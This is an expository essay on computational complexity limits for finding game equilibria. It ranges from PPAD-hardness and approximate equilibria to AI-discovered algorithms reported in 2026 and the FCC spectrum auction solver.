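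One way to find a three-coloured triangle is to treat each tiny triangle as a room and each side with one red and one green end as a door. A room with all three colours has one door, and every other room has either none or two. Someone who enters from outside and keeps going through the next door will therefore never revisit a room, and will either end up in a three-coloured room or leave the building. The building has an odd number of outer doors, so at least one walk must end inside. The same construction works in higher dimensions, which larger games require.

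### Why equilibria are as hard as path-following

This chain shows that finding an equilibrium is no harder than End-of-the-Line. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that it is also no easier. They start from an arbitrary network and draw its paths as curves in a cube. They then define a continuous function that moves points along the curves and has approximate fixed points only near the ends of paths. Next, they construct a game that computes this function. Each player's probability of choosing one of two actions represents a number, and the payoffs ensure that in equilibrium one player's number is, for example, the sum of two others. Many such players together compute the function, and each equilibrium of the game reveals an end of a path in the original network. Finally, they reduce the game to one with four players.

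Other proofs soon extended the result from four players to three. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two-player games. There had been reason to hope that these would be easier, because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, while a three-player game may not. The two-player problem stays PPAD-complete for approximate equilibria if ε has to shrink as any fixed power of 1/n. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD, including the approximation of fixed points in general.

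*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes the search for an equilibrium as "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be", given that an equilibrium always exists. That guarantee keeps the search from being NP-complete. If it were, every logical formula with no solution would have a short proof that it has none, namely an equilibrium of the corresponding game. Most complexity theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist.

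As evidence that PPAD is hard, *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites the query bound and proofs that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms if certain cryptographic assumptions are true. These conditional proofs are respectable evidence, but they are weaker than an unconditional proof because cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail.

If these problems are hard for every algorithm, they are also hard for markets and groups of people. Daskalakis and colleagues take their result as evidence that in some games, players would need a prohibitively long time to reach an equilibrium. This makes the hardness less damaging to the case for AI, because when nobody can find the equilibrium, the other players are probably not playing it, and an adviser gains more from predicting what they will actually do than from computing the equilibrium.

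A related bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Suppose each player has N strategies and knows only their own payoffs, and the players exchange messages until one of them knows an approximate equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that the number of bits the players must exchange grows at least as fast as a fixed power of N when ε is small enough. Göös and Rubinstein later raised the bound to almost N², which is nearly as many bits as it takes to send a whole payoff table. Roughgarden points out in his lectures that this bound holds however much computing each player does in private. In zero-sum games, by contrast, smooth fictitious play needs only about (log N)² bits for a fixed ε.

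### Finding a good equilibrium

People who ask for the optimal solution to a wage dispute want a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a good one exists is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm strengthened that result by building a game from a logical formula.

The formula has n variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several variables to have a stated value. Each player can name a variable and a value for it, challenge the opponent on a variable, challenge the opponent on a clause, or play safe. The payoffs work like this:

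- Two players who name values earn 1 each, unless they contradict each other.
- Playing safe earns 1 against any other action and 0 against another safe player. Any other action against a safe player earns −2.
- Challenging a variable earns more than 1, on average, if the opponent names values but names that variable too rarely.
- Challenging a clause earns 2 if none of the values the opponent names satisfies that clause.

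If both players play safe, neither can gain by deviating, so this game always has an equilibrium that is easy to find, in which both get 0. In every other equilibrium, both players choose at random, with equal probability, among n values, one per variable, that together satisfy the formula, and each gets 1. Deciding whether the players can get more than 0 in an equilibrium is therefore exactly as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

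Here, only the requirement that the equilibrium be good makes the problem hard. It remains hard even when, as in this game, the better equilibrium gives the players the highest total payoff possible. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard, because their number is one more than the number of solutions to the formula.

### Correlated equilibria

These problems become much easier if the players can use a correlated equilibrium. In the bargaining game, the unknowns are then the probabilities with which the shared device picks each of the four cells, and the condition that nobody wants to disobey is linear in them. For example, when A hears "soft", obeying must earn at least as much as switching to hard:

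5 × P(soft, soft) + 3 × P(soft, hard) ≥ 7 × P(soft, soft) + 0 × P(soft, hard)

Three similar constraints cover A's "hard" instruction and B's two instructions. A linear program can then find the correlated equilibrium that is best by whatever linear standard we choose. If the aim is for the companies to split the profit evenly as often as possible, the best plan recommends the even split 3/7 of the time and each of the two unequal splits 2/7 of the time. If the even split were recommended more often, a company told "soft" would do better by bargaining hard. Under this plan, no deal collapses and each company averages 5.

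Halpern notes that Gilboa and Zemel also proved that the question they had shown to be NP-complete for Nash equilibria can be answered in polynomial time for correlated equilibria, given a full payoff table.

A game with 50 players and two actions each has 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, so its full payoff table is enormous. Roughgarden reports that a polynomial-time algorithm can still find a correlated equilibrium for many games with a short description, such as those in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. The algorithm mainly requires a fast way to compute each player's expected payoff from the probabilities with which the players choose their actions.

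This is one of the more encouraging results in the theory for the benefits of AI, because a trusted AI could act as the device without anyone first having to solve a PPAD-complete problem. But the players have to accept its recommendations, and the linear program requires their true payoffs as input.

### Approximate equilibria

The problem also becomes easier if we accept an approximate equilibrium. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every two-player game has one that is simple to write down. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has n actions, there is an ε-equilibrium in which each player draws at random from a list of k actions, possibly with repeats, where k is at least 12 ln n / ε².

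The proof starts with an exact equilibrium, which Nash's theorem guarantees. It then replaces each player's equilibrium mix with a sample of k actions drawn at random from that mix. Just as a random poll approximates public opinion, each action's average payoff against the sample is probably close to its payoff against the original mix. With k this large, the chance that the payoff of any of the 2n actions is too far off is less than 1, so at least one pair of samples must form an approximate equilibrium.

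An algorithm can try every pair of lists of length k and check each one, without needing the exact equilibrium. For a fixed ε, the number of pairs grows roughly as n to the power of log n. Computer scientists call this growth quasi-polynomial, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential.

For games of moderate size, this method is worse than the exhaustive search over supports. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives k ≈ 8,290, so the "short" list is more than eight times as long as the list of all the actions. There are about 10²⁷⁵⁰ pairs of lists to try, whereas the exhaustive search would need to try only about 10⁶⁰² pairs of supports and would find an exact equilibrium. At this accuracy, k stays above n until n is about 11,200, and the method has more pairs to try than the exhaustive search until n is about 44,000. By then, both would have to try more than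 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰ pairs.

These figures describe the simplest version of the algorithm with the constant from the proof, and shorter lists may well be enough in most games. The theorem is more useful for showing that good approximate strategies need not be complicated. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* extends the idea to many players. In a game with n players and m actions each, lists whose length grows only as log m + log n are enough.

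Lipton and colleagues also show that structure in the payoffs can greatly reduce the computation needed. The rank of a payoff table is the number of independent patterns in its rows. If both players' tables have rank r, some exact equilibrium uses at most r + 1 actions per player. With 1,000 actions per player and rank 2, this cuts the pairs of supports to check from 10⁶⁰² to about 3 × 10¹⁶, a large but feasible number. An AI that recognised such structure in a real conflict would gain far more from it than from faster hardware.

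### A near-matching lower bound

For constant ε, the problem is unlikely to be PPAD-complete. *Computing Nash Equilibria* points out that if it were, the quasi-polynomial algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. The open question was whether a polynomial-time algorithm existed for every fixed ε.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, assumed that solving the End-of-the-Line problem takes exponential time. He proved that, under this assumption, there is some constant ε above zero for which finding an ε-equilibrium in a game with N actions per player takes close to N^(log N) steps. This nearly matches the running time of the algorithm by Lipton and colleagues. His proof translates an End-of-the-Line problem of size s into a game where N is roughly 2^(√s), so log N is about √s and N^(log N) is about 2ˢ.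 A much faster algorithm for the game would therefore solve End-of-the-Line in much less than exponential time.

Rubinstein assumes that this is impossible, a hypothesis he calls ETH for PPAD. He doubted that anyone would refute it, because the known query bounds are exponential. But Roughgarden called its plausibility far from clear, even for someone who accepts the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

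A computer can rewrite "find another end of a path" as a 3-SAT formula of proportional size, so a sufficiently fast algorithm for 3-SAT would refute both hypotheses. Rubinstein's bound therefore applies only if solving 3-SAT takes close to exponential time.

The bound also does not rule out fast algorithms for rough answers, because the constant in the theorem is small. By 2022, researchers had polynomial-time algorithms for ε = 1/3. In a dispute with payoffs from 0 to 1, however, a possible gain of 1/3 gives a player a strong incentive to deviate.

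### Games with short rules

All these running times assume that the input is the full payoff table. The rules of chess and Go fit on a few pages, but their payoff tables would be astronomically large. If the input is the rules and a position, "polynomial time" means polynomial in the size of the board, not of the table.

Generalised chess is intractable in this sense. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that it is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Exponential time is enough because an n × n board has at most exponentially many positions, so a program can list them all, mark the finished games, and work backwards. Exponential time is also necessary, because any other problem in EXPTIME can be encoded as a position in the game. Robson's proof assumes the traditional Japanese rules and does not carry over to rules that forbid repeating any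 earlier position.

These theorems are about boards of every size, and they imply nothing about ordinary chess or 19 × 19 Go. Chess has only one starting position, so a program that just printed the correct result, such as "draw" or "White wins", would answer who wins with perfect play, although no one knows which result is correct.

Cooperation can be even harder than competition. Suppose two robots share a goal, but each sees only its own sensor readings and they cannot communicate. A plan must specify each robot's action after every possible sequence of observations. With two possible readings per step, a robot has about a million such sequences over 20 steps. If it also has two possible actions, the number of plans for that robot alone has more than 315,000 digits. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for such teams is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems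 whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems are provably outside P. If the robots could share all their observations freely, they could plan as a single decision-maker, which theorists believe is much easier.

Solving a game takes less computation if the input is the full tree of possible moves and observations. Two-player zero-sum games can then be solved in polynomial time, provided that no player forgets anything. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) treats a team with limited communication as a single forgetful player. Deciding whether such a player can reach a target payoff is NP-complete, up to a very small error.

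A game between a forgetful player and an opponent may have no equilibrium. In one of their examples, a penalty taker picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before the kick. The shot fails unless the two choices match. If the kicker randomises evenly both times, the choices differ and the shot fails half the time, so always picking one side would be better. But then the keeper would always dive to that side. Nash's theorem does not apply, because a forgetful kicker cannot toss one coin and use the result for both choices.

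No algorithm can solve the hardest games. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed in 2019 how to set up a position in the card game Magic: The Gathering that simulates a computer able to run any program. Creatures on the table represent the symbols in the computer's memory, and the rules force every move from then on. If the program eventually stops, one player wins, and if it runs forever, the game is a draw. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop, so no algorithm can always tell who will win a game of Magic.

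No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit, but it matters little in practice because the proof relies on positions that can grow without bound, and players would almost never reach one by accident. An AI could still evaluate nearly every position that comes up in a real match.

### Physical limits

For a board of fixed size, the relevant limit is how much computing physics allows. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if limited only by the laws of physics. In 2002, he estimated how much computing the observable universe could have done since the Big Bang. John Tromp computed the exact number of legal Go positions in 2016.

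| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Legal positions on a 19 × 19 Go board | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Operations per second, one-kilogram computer | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Operations in the observable universe so far | 10¹²⁰ |
| Bits in the observable universe, leaving out gravity | 10⁹⁰ |

A table with one bit for every Go position would need about 10⁸⁰ times more storage than the universe has. Even if every operation since the Big Bang had filled in one entry, less than one part in 10⁵⁰ of the table would be complete. Lloyd's limits depend on energy and time, not on the quality of the program, so even a superintelligent AI could not solve Go by listing every position in a table.

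A game can sometimes be solved without examining every possible line of play. To prove that a player can force a draw, one has to consider every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each. If both sides have ten moves per turn and the game lasts 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ possible games, but the proof may need only 10¹⁰ of them. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but Schaeffer's team needed only roughly 10¹⁴ calculations to prove that the game is a draw.

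Some games have much better shortcuts. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 objects each, there are about 10³⁰⁰ positions, far more than in Go. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and checks whether each column contains an even number of 1s. If every column does, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1.

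A huge number of positions is therefore not enough to make a game hard. Go programs beat the best human players without a table of positions, but nobody has found a rule like Bouton's for 19 × 19 Go or proved that none exists.

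## Which computational limits are proved, and whether they bind in practice

Some of the limits in the previous section have been proved unconditionally, so no future discovery can remove them. Others hold only if no better algorithm exists, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems found several algorithms that most experts had not expected.

| Limit on solving games | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No algorithm can decide who wins every position in Magic | Proof |
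| No polynomial-time algorithm solves generalised chess | Proof |
| Players who know only their own payoffs must exchange almost N² bits to find an approximate equilibrium | Proof |
| No polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a good equilibrium exists | P ≠ NP |
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium in every two-player game | The hardest PPAD problems being outside P |
| No algorithm finds close approximate equilibria much faster than quasi-polynomial time | ETH for PPAD |

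### Limits with a complete proof

The limit on chess comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The proof constructs a problem that every fast program gets wrong on at least one input. It uses a program D, which takes the text of another program P as input. D runs P on P's own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text. If P finishes in that time, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise, D answers "yes".

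Suppose that some polynomial-time program Q always gave the same answers as D. We could add useless lines to Q until its text was so long that Q finished well within 2ⁿ steps. D would then run Q on Q's own text and give the opposite answer, so the two programs would differ on that input, contradicting the assumption. D's problem therefore takes more than polynomial time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to turn any exponential-time computation, including D's, into a chess position on a board of polynomial size, so no polynomial-time method for generalised chess can exist either.

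The theorem applies to a superintelligent AI that runs on an ordinary computer, because any such AI is a program. It does not cover programs that make random choices and occasionally make mistakes, although theorists expect those to fail too.

But the theorem describes only how the running time eventually grows. For example, 2^(n^0.1) eventually grows faster than any polynomial, yet is smaller than n² for every n from 2 to about 4 × 10²¹.

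### Limits that rest on conjectures

Bill Gasarch drafted a note around 2024 comparing the evidence for several hardness conjectures. He published it in a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after AI had refuted three of them within about a month. These were the conjectures about 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) and APSP (finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network), and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

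Gasarch's note gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. Only the first reason applied to the three conjectures that were disproved. For example, a fast algorithm for 3SUM would speed up only 15 to 20 closely related problems.

The evidence that PPAD problems are hard is stronger than the evidence for 3SUM but weaker than the evidence for NP-hard problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player equilibria would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently and break some cryptographic assumptions, but it is not known to make all of NP easy. If P = NP, every PPAD problem is easy too, while a proof that P ≠ NP would leave the difficulty of PPAD open. The limit on finding any equilibrium at all is therefore less secure than the limit on finding a good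 one.

The new algorithms for the first two problems are barely faster than the old ones. Anthropic reduced the time for 3SUM from about n² to n^1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new algorithm adds no overhead.

### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula with at most three variables per clause. For a formula with n variables, the algorithm takes 2^{O(n log log n/√log n)} steps, times a polynomial in the formula's size. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the exponent had to be at least some fixed fraction of n, but in the new bound the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero.

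Anthropic had found its own refutation ten days earlier. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model that produced 14 million tokens of output without human input. Both companies have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, although OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof a month later. They say the main ideas are their own and that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

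The saving appears very slowly as formulas grow. The table below uses base-2 logarithms and sets the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound to 1.

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 100% |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 75% |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 50% |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 31% |

The actual algorithm starts to help only on even larger inputs. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* uses the original paper's parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every assignment for all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number is more than 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰, whereas the observable universe could store only about 10⁹⁰ bits. A simpler version in the main text is an exhaustive search up to 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables, so no computer could hold a formula on which either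 version saves time.

Even in theory, the algorithm does not speed up everything in NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it doesn't improve on known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating a map into a 3-SAT formula creates too many variables. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^{n^{o(1)}} steps, and the new bound is much larger than that. He also notes that a result derived from ETH may still be true even though ETH is false.

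### An older hypothesis takes over

Hundreds of papers had used ETH to prove lower bounds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these bounds survive almost unchanged under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The paper also proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for every constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with this because the exponent in their running time, n log log n/√log n, eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε.

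Their conversion rule depends on how much a formula grows when it is translated into another problem. If a formula of size s becomes an instance of size about s^b, then under the older hypothesis no algorithm solves the other problem in 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps on inputs of size L, for any ε > 0. One standard translation turns a formula into a map, and the task is to find a round trip that visits every point once. The map's size is about the square of the formula's, so b is 2. Under ETH, the exponent in the running time for this task must grow at least as fast as √L. Under the older hypothesis, it must grow faster than L^0.499, for example.

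The conversion rule also applies to games. Before 2026, researchers had shown how to turn a formula of size s into a two-player game with roughly 2^(√s) actions. Finding an approximate equilibrium of this game with a nearly maximal total payoff reveals whether the formula has a solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding such equilibria would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√n) steps, a far greater improvement than the one in October. For a game with N actions, the rule excludes running times of N^((log N)^(1−ε)). The lower bound for good approximate equilibria is therefore nearly as strong as before, though it now depends on a different conjecture.

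Brunner and colleagues prepare for this hypothesis to fail too. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.9) steps would refute it, but one could still conjecture that no algorithm takes fewer than 2^(n^0.5) steps.

### Whether ETH for PPAD survives

Rubinstein's lower bound covers approximate equilibria of any quality and assumes ETH for PPAD instead. The October algorithm affects this hypothesis too, because an End-of-the-Line problem translates into a 3-SAT formula of proportional size. A solution is the name of another end of a path, and the algorithm can find one by fixing the digits of the name one at a time and checking after each whether a solution remains. If the problem's circuits have M logic gates in total, this takes 2^{O(M log log M/√log M)} steps.

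ETH for PPAD survives the new algorithm in the form that Rubinstein used, and so does his lower bound. His version requires only 2^{Ω̃(M)} steps, where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than M by a factor of any fixed power of log M. The new algorithm shrinks the exponent by a factor of less than √log M, which is allowed. A stronger hypothesis requiring at least 2^{cM} steps for some constant c would now be false. To refute Rubinstein's version, an algorithm would have to shrink the exponent by more than every fixed power of log M, for example by solving End-of-the-Line in 2^(M^0.99) steps.

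Theorists continue to build on this version of the hypothesis. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) both state it with the same allowance. The second paper also extends the limit to much rougher answers. Rubinstein's theorem applied only to some small ε, but the paper shows that, if the hypothesis holds, then for any fixed ε below 1 there are games with a fixed number of players in which finding an ε-equilibrium takes about quasi-polynomial time.

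The hypothesis is nevertheless harder to trust than it was a year ago. Part of its appeal was the analogy with ETH, which no longer supports it. The remaining support is the query bound, which covers only algorithms that cannot look inside the circuits. Algorithms that can look inside might do better, since 3-SAT shows that a problem's inner structure can be exploited in unexpected ways.

### A PCP theorem for PPAD

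AI has also strengthened some limits. The construction that turns a formula into a game with 2^(√s) actions uses birthday repetition. Each player receives a random batch of about √s variables or clauses and must give values for all of them. Two batches of that size are likely to overlap, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday, so contradictory answers tend to show up. A player can answer a batch in roughly 2^(√s) ways, which is why the game has that many actions.

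This works only if every wrong solution contains many mistakes, since random batches would usually miss a single mistake. For NP, the PCP theorem guarantees this by showing how to rewrite a formula so that, if the original has no solution, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the new clauses. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains that PPAD had no equivalent theorem, so Rubinstein had to prove his lower bound another way. Yakov Babichenko and colleagues had conjectured a version for PPAD, in which satisfying most of the conditions in a certain problem would be as hard as satisfying all of them.

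The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October, lists a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD. "Quasilinear" means that the rewritten problem is larger than the original by at most a factor of some power of a logarithm, so an assumed lower bound carries over with little loss. The theorem weakens the hope that slightly relaxing the requirements would make equilibria easy to find, but it does not prove that PPAD is hard.

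The same catalogue includes a proof, formalised in Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate many optimisation problems. One of these is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A polynomial-time method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard.

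### Games on graphs

The largest gains for solving games concern two players who move a token around a network forever. In a mean-payoff game, each move has a reward that one player, Min, pays to the other, Max, and each cares about the long-run average. Suppose Max controls position A and Min controls position B:

- At A, Max can stay for a reward of 1 or move to B for a reward of 5.
- At B, Min can stay and pay 2 or return to A for a reward of −2.

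If Max always stays at A, the average is 1. If Max moves to B, Min can stay there, which makes the average 2, or return to A, which makes it (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. Min therefore always returns to A, Max always moves to B, and the value is 1.5. With 100 positions and two choices at each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of fixed plans, and for decades nobody knew a polynomial-time method.

In a related game, called a parity game, Alice wins if the largest number that the token visits infinitely often is even. Engineers use parity games to check whether hardware or software meets its specification whatever its environment does. Five researchers found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017, as Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) recounts. OpenAI's model extended quasi-polynomial running time to mean-payoff games in September 2026 and, in October, to their stochastic version,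 in which chance decides the move at some positions.

The October algorithm takes 2^{O((log L)²)} steps for an input of L bits. For L = 1,000 and a hidden constant of 1, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to carry out.

Within weeks, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) improved on part of this with a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance. The algorithm works on a version of the game that discounts later rewards so slightly that the best plans are also best in the original game. It starts with an arbitrary plan for each player and computes what each plan guarantees against the best reply. The true value lies between the two guarantees, and each round of changes to the plans at least halves the largest gap between them.

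| Type of game | Best worst-case time before September 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Quasi-polynomial | Polynomial |
| Mean-payoff without chance | Subexponential | Polynomial |
| Mean-payoff with chance | Subexponential | Quasi-polynomial |

The first row follows from the second, because a standard translation turns parity games into mean-payoff games. For games with k chance positions, the algorithm by Lu and colleagues takes N^{O(2ᵏ)} operations, where N is the size of the network. That is polynomial for any fixed k, but with five chance positions the exponent is already a constant times 32. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) covers a related class of games with chance differently, by approximating the fixed point of a function that moves points closer together.

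An algorithm can determine which player is ahead without finding the best moves. OpenAI's October algorithm identifies the positions from which Max can secure an average of at least zero. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that finding the best moves from known values can be as hard as solving the game from scratch. Lu and colleagues' algorithm finds both the values and the moves.

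These algorithms are progress on a long-standing problem, but they take a complete list of positions as input. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number is impractical. The algorithms also apply only to two-player zero-sum games in which both players see everything, which excludes most bargaining and diplomacy.

### Linear programs

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Earlier polynomial-time methods, such as Khachiyan's, may need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. With the new algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

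This applies directly to zero-sum games and correlated equilibria, since both reduce to linear programs. The bound on operations for a payoff table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns is now the same whether its entries have three digits or three thousand. Few real payoffs are known to more than a few digits, so the direct benefit is small. The same OpenAI paper helped more indirectly, because Lu and colleagues adapted one of its constructions to solve their mean-payoff games.

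OpenAI released a second result on the same day, with a Lean proof, showing that the textbook simplex method cannot run in polynomial time. The method moves along the edges of a many-sided shape, and on some shapes even the shortest path between some corners takes more than polynomially many steps. The optimisation researcher Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the result's practical relevance limited. The smallest such shape in the proof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real software does not follow the textbook method. She and her colleagues had already shown that a version of the method that slightly perturbs the constraints runs in polynomial time.

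### P versus NP is still open

As of early December 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given for the October release, and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

On 3 December, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reported two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, which says that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, differ. The result fits the expectation that P and NP differ too, but does not imply it.

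One conditional limit comes from *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026), which concerns functions that never decrease when their inputs increase. Such functions describe games in which each player wants to do more when the others do more, as in some arms races and price wars. Economists often regard these games as well behaved because they always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, finding such an equilibrium can still be intractable when each player has many options.

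### The case that complexity is no obstacle

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can infer little from these results about how capable an AI could become. Part of the argument rests on the difference between worst cases and typical inputs, which also underlies Genewein and colleagues' more moderate view. The rest concerns constant factors, approximation and the value of small advantages.

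Complexity theory ignores constant factors, but they can be enormous. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster hardware and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Speed-ups this large can make a problem of fixed size solvable in practice, but they help much less against exponential growth. If running time doubles with each added unit of input, a 43,000-fold speed-up allows only about 15 more units.

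When a problem is intractable to solve exactly, algorithms can often still find a solution close enough for practical use. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet the best known tour of 1.9 million places around the world is provably within 0.05% of the shortest, a gap that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

Small advantages also add up. A player who wins 55% of rounds wins a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match about 99.9% of the time. An AI that is only slightly better than its rivals at each decision could therefore end up far ahead of them, even if every further improvement were hard to achieve.

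This is a good argument that complexity theory does not prevent an AI from outperforming people. It gives much weaker support to the second premise, that an AI could compute optimal solutions fast. Approximation only gets close to the optimum, and small advantages matter because they beat an opponent, even if the play is far from optimal. In a general-sum game, they may also not increase the two sides' total gains.

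Fortnow goes further than Gwern by writing, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. He asks what it would add apart from breaking codes. He also predicts that no version of the ETH algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. That method guesses values until it reaches a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it, and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It can take exponential time, but it often solves industrial formulas with millions of variables.

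### Hard instances by chance and by design

The same programs have difficulty with much smaller formulas if the clauses are random. When there are about 4.27 clauses per variable, a random formula is about as likely to have a solution as not. Proving that such a formula has no solution becomes impractical beyond several hundred variables. Industrial formulas seem to be easier because they have structure that a program can exploit, so a program that does well on them may not do well on a problem without that structure.

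People can also make hard instances on purpose. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product. Fortnow's one exception, cryptography, matters more in games than in engineering because an opponent may deliberately try to be hard to analyse.

In the penalty kick, for example, even a keeper who isn't clever could follow a short program that chooses dives with a cryptographic random-number generator and a secret key. If the generator is secure, no feasible computation can predict the next dive from the earlier ones, so the kicker, however intelligent, can do at most negligibly better than the 66% that optimal play guarantees.

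Contracts can involve hard problems too. In 2010, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described a seller who bundles many assets into financial products and knows which assets are bad. The seller can make a few products very likely to fail by concentrating the bad assets in them. Buyers can see which assets are in each product, but to detect the manipulation they must find an unusually dense cluster in a large network, which researchers believe is intractable for some patterns. An AI advising the buyer might do better to demand a simpler contract than to search for the cluster.

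Similarly, the cryptographic evidence about PPAD implies that someone could generate instances of End-of-the-Line that are hard on average and convert them into two-player games whose equilibria nobody can find. But these games would be large and highly artificial, and no one has shown that ordinary commercial or military conflicts resemble them.

### The US spectrum auction

From March 2016 to March 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran an auction that depended on solving NP-hard problems quickly. The FCC wanted to buy out some television stations, move the others into fewer channels, and sell the freed frequencies to mobile operators. Nearby stations cannot share a channel, so deciding whether a set of stations fits into the available channels is a form of graph colouring, an NP-complete problem.

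The FCC offered each station a high price to give up its licence and then gradually lowered the offers. Before each cut to a station's offer, the auction software had to check that the station could still stay on air alongside all the stations that had already chosen to. If the station could not, its price stopped falling. The software had about a minute for each check.

General-purpose optimisation software could not do this reliably on a national scale. Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown built a specialised solver that translated each check into a logical formula with up to tens of thousands of variables. Most checks differed from an earlier one by only one station, so the solver first tried to adjust the old channel assignment near the new station. It also stored solutions for reuse and ran several algorithms in parallel. The team had tuned these algorithms automatically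 on simulated auctions. The solver solved almost all the checks in time.

In the rare cases when the solver ran out of time, the auction software treated the station as one that did not fit and stopped lowering its price. The FCC might then pay more than necessary, but it would never promise a channel that did not exist. It paid about $10 billion to 175 stations, and mobile operators paid $19.8 billion for the frequencies.

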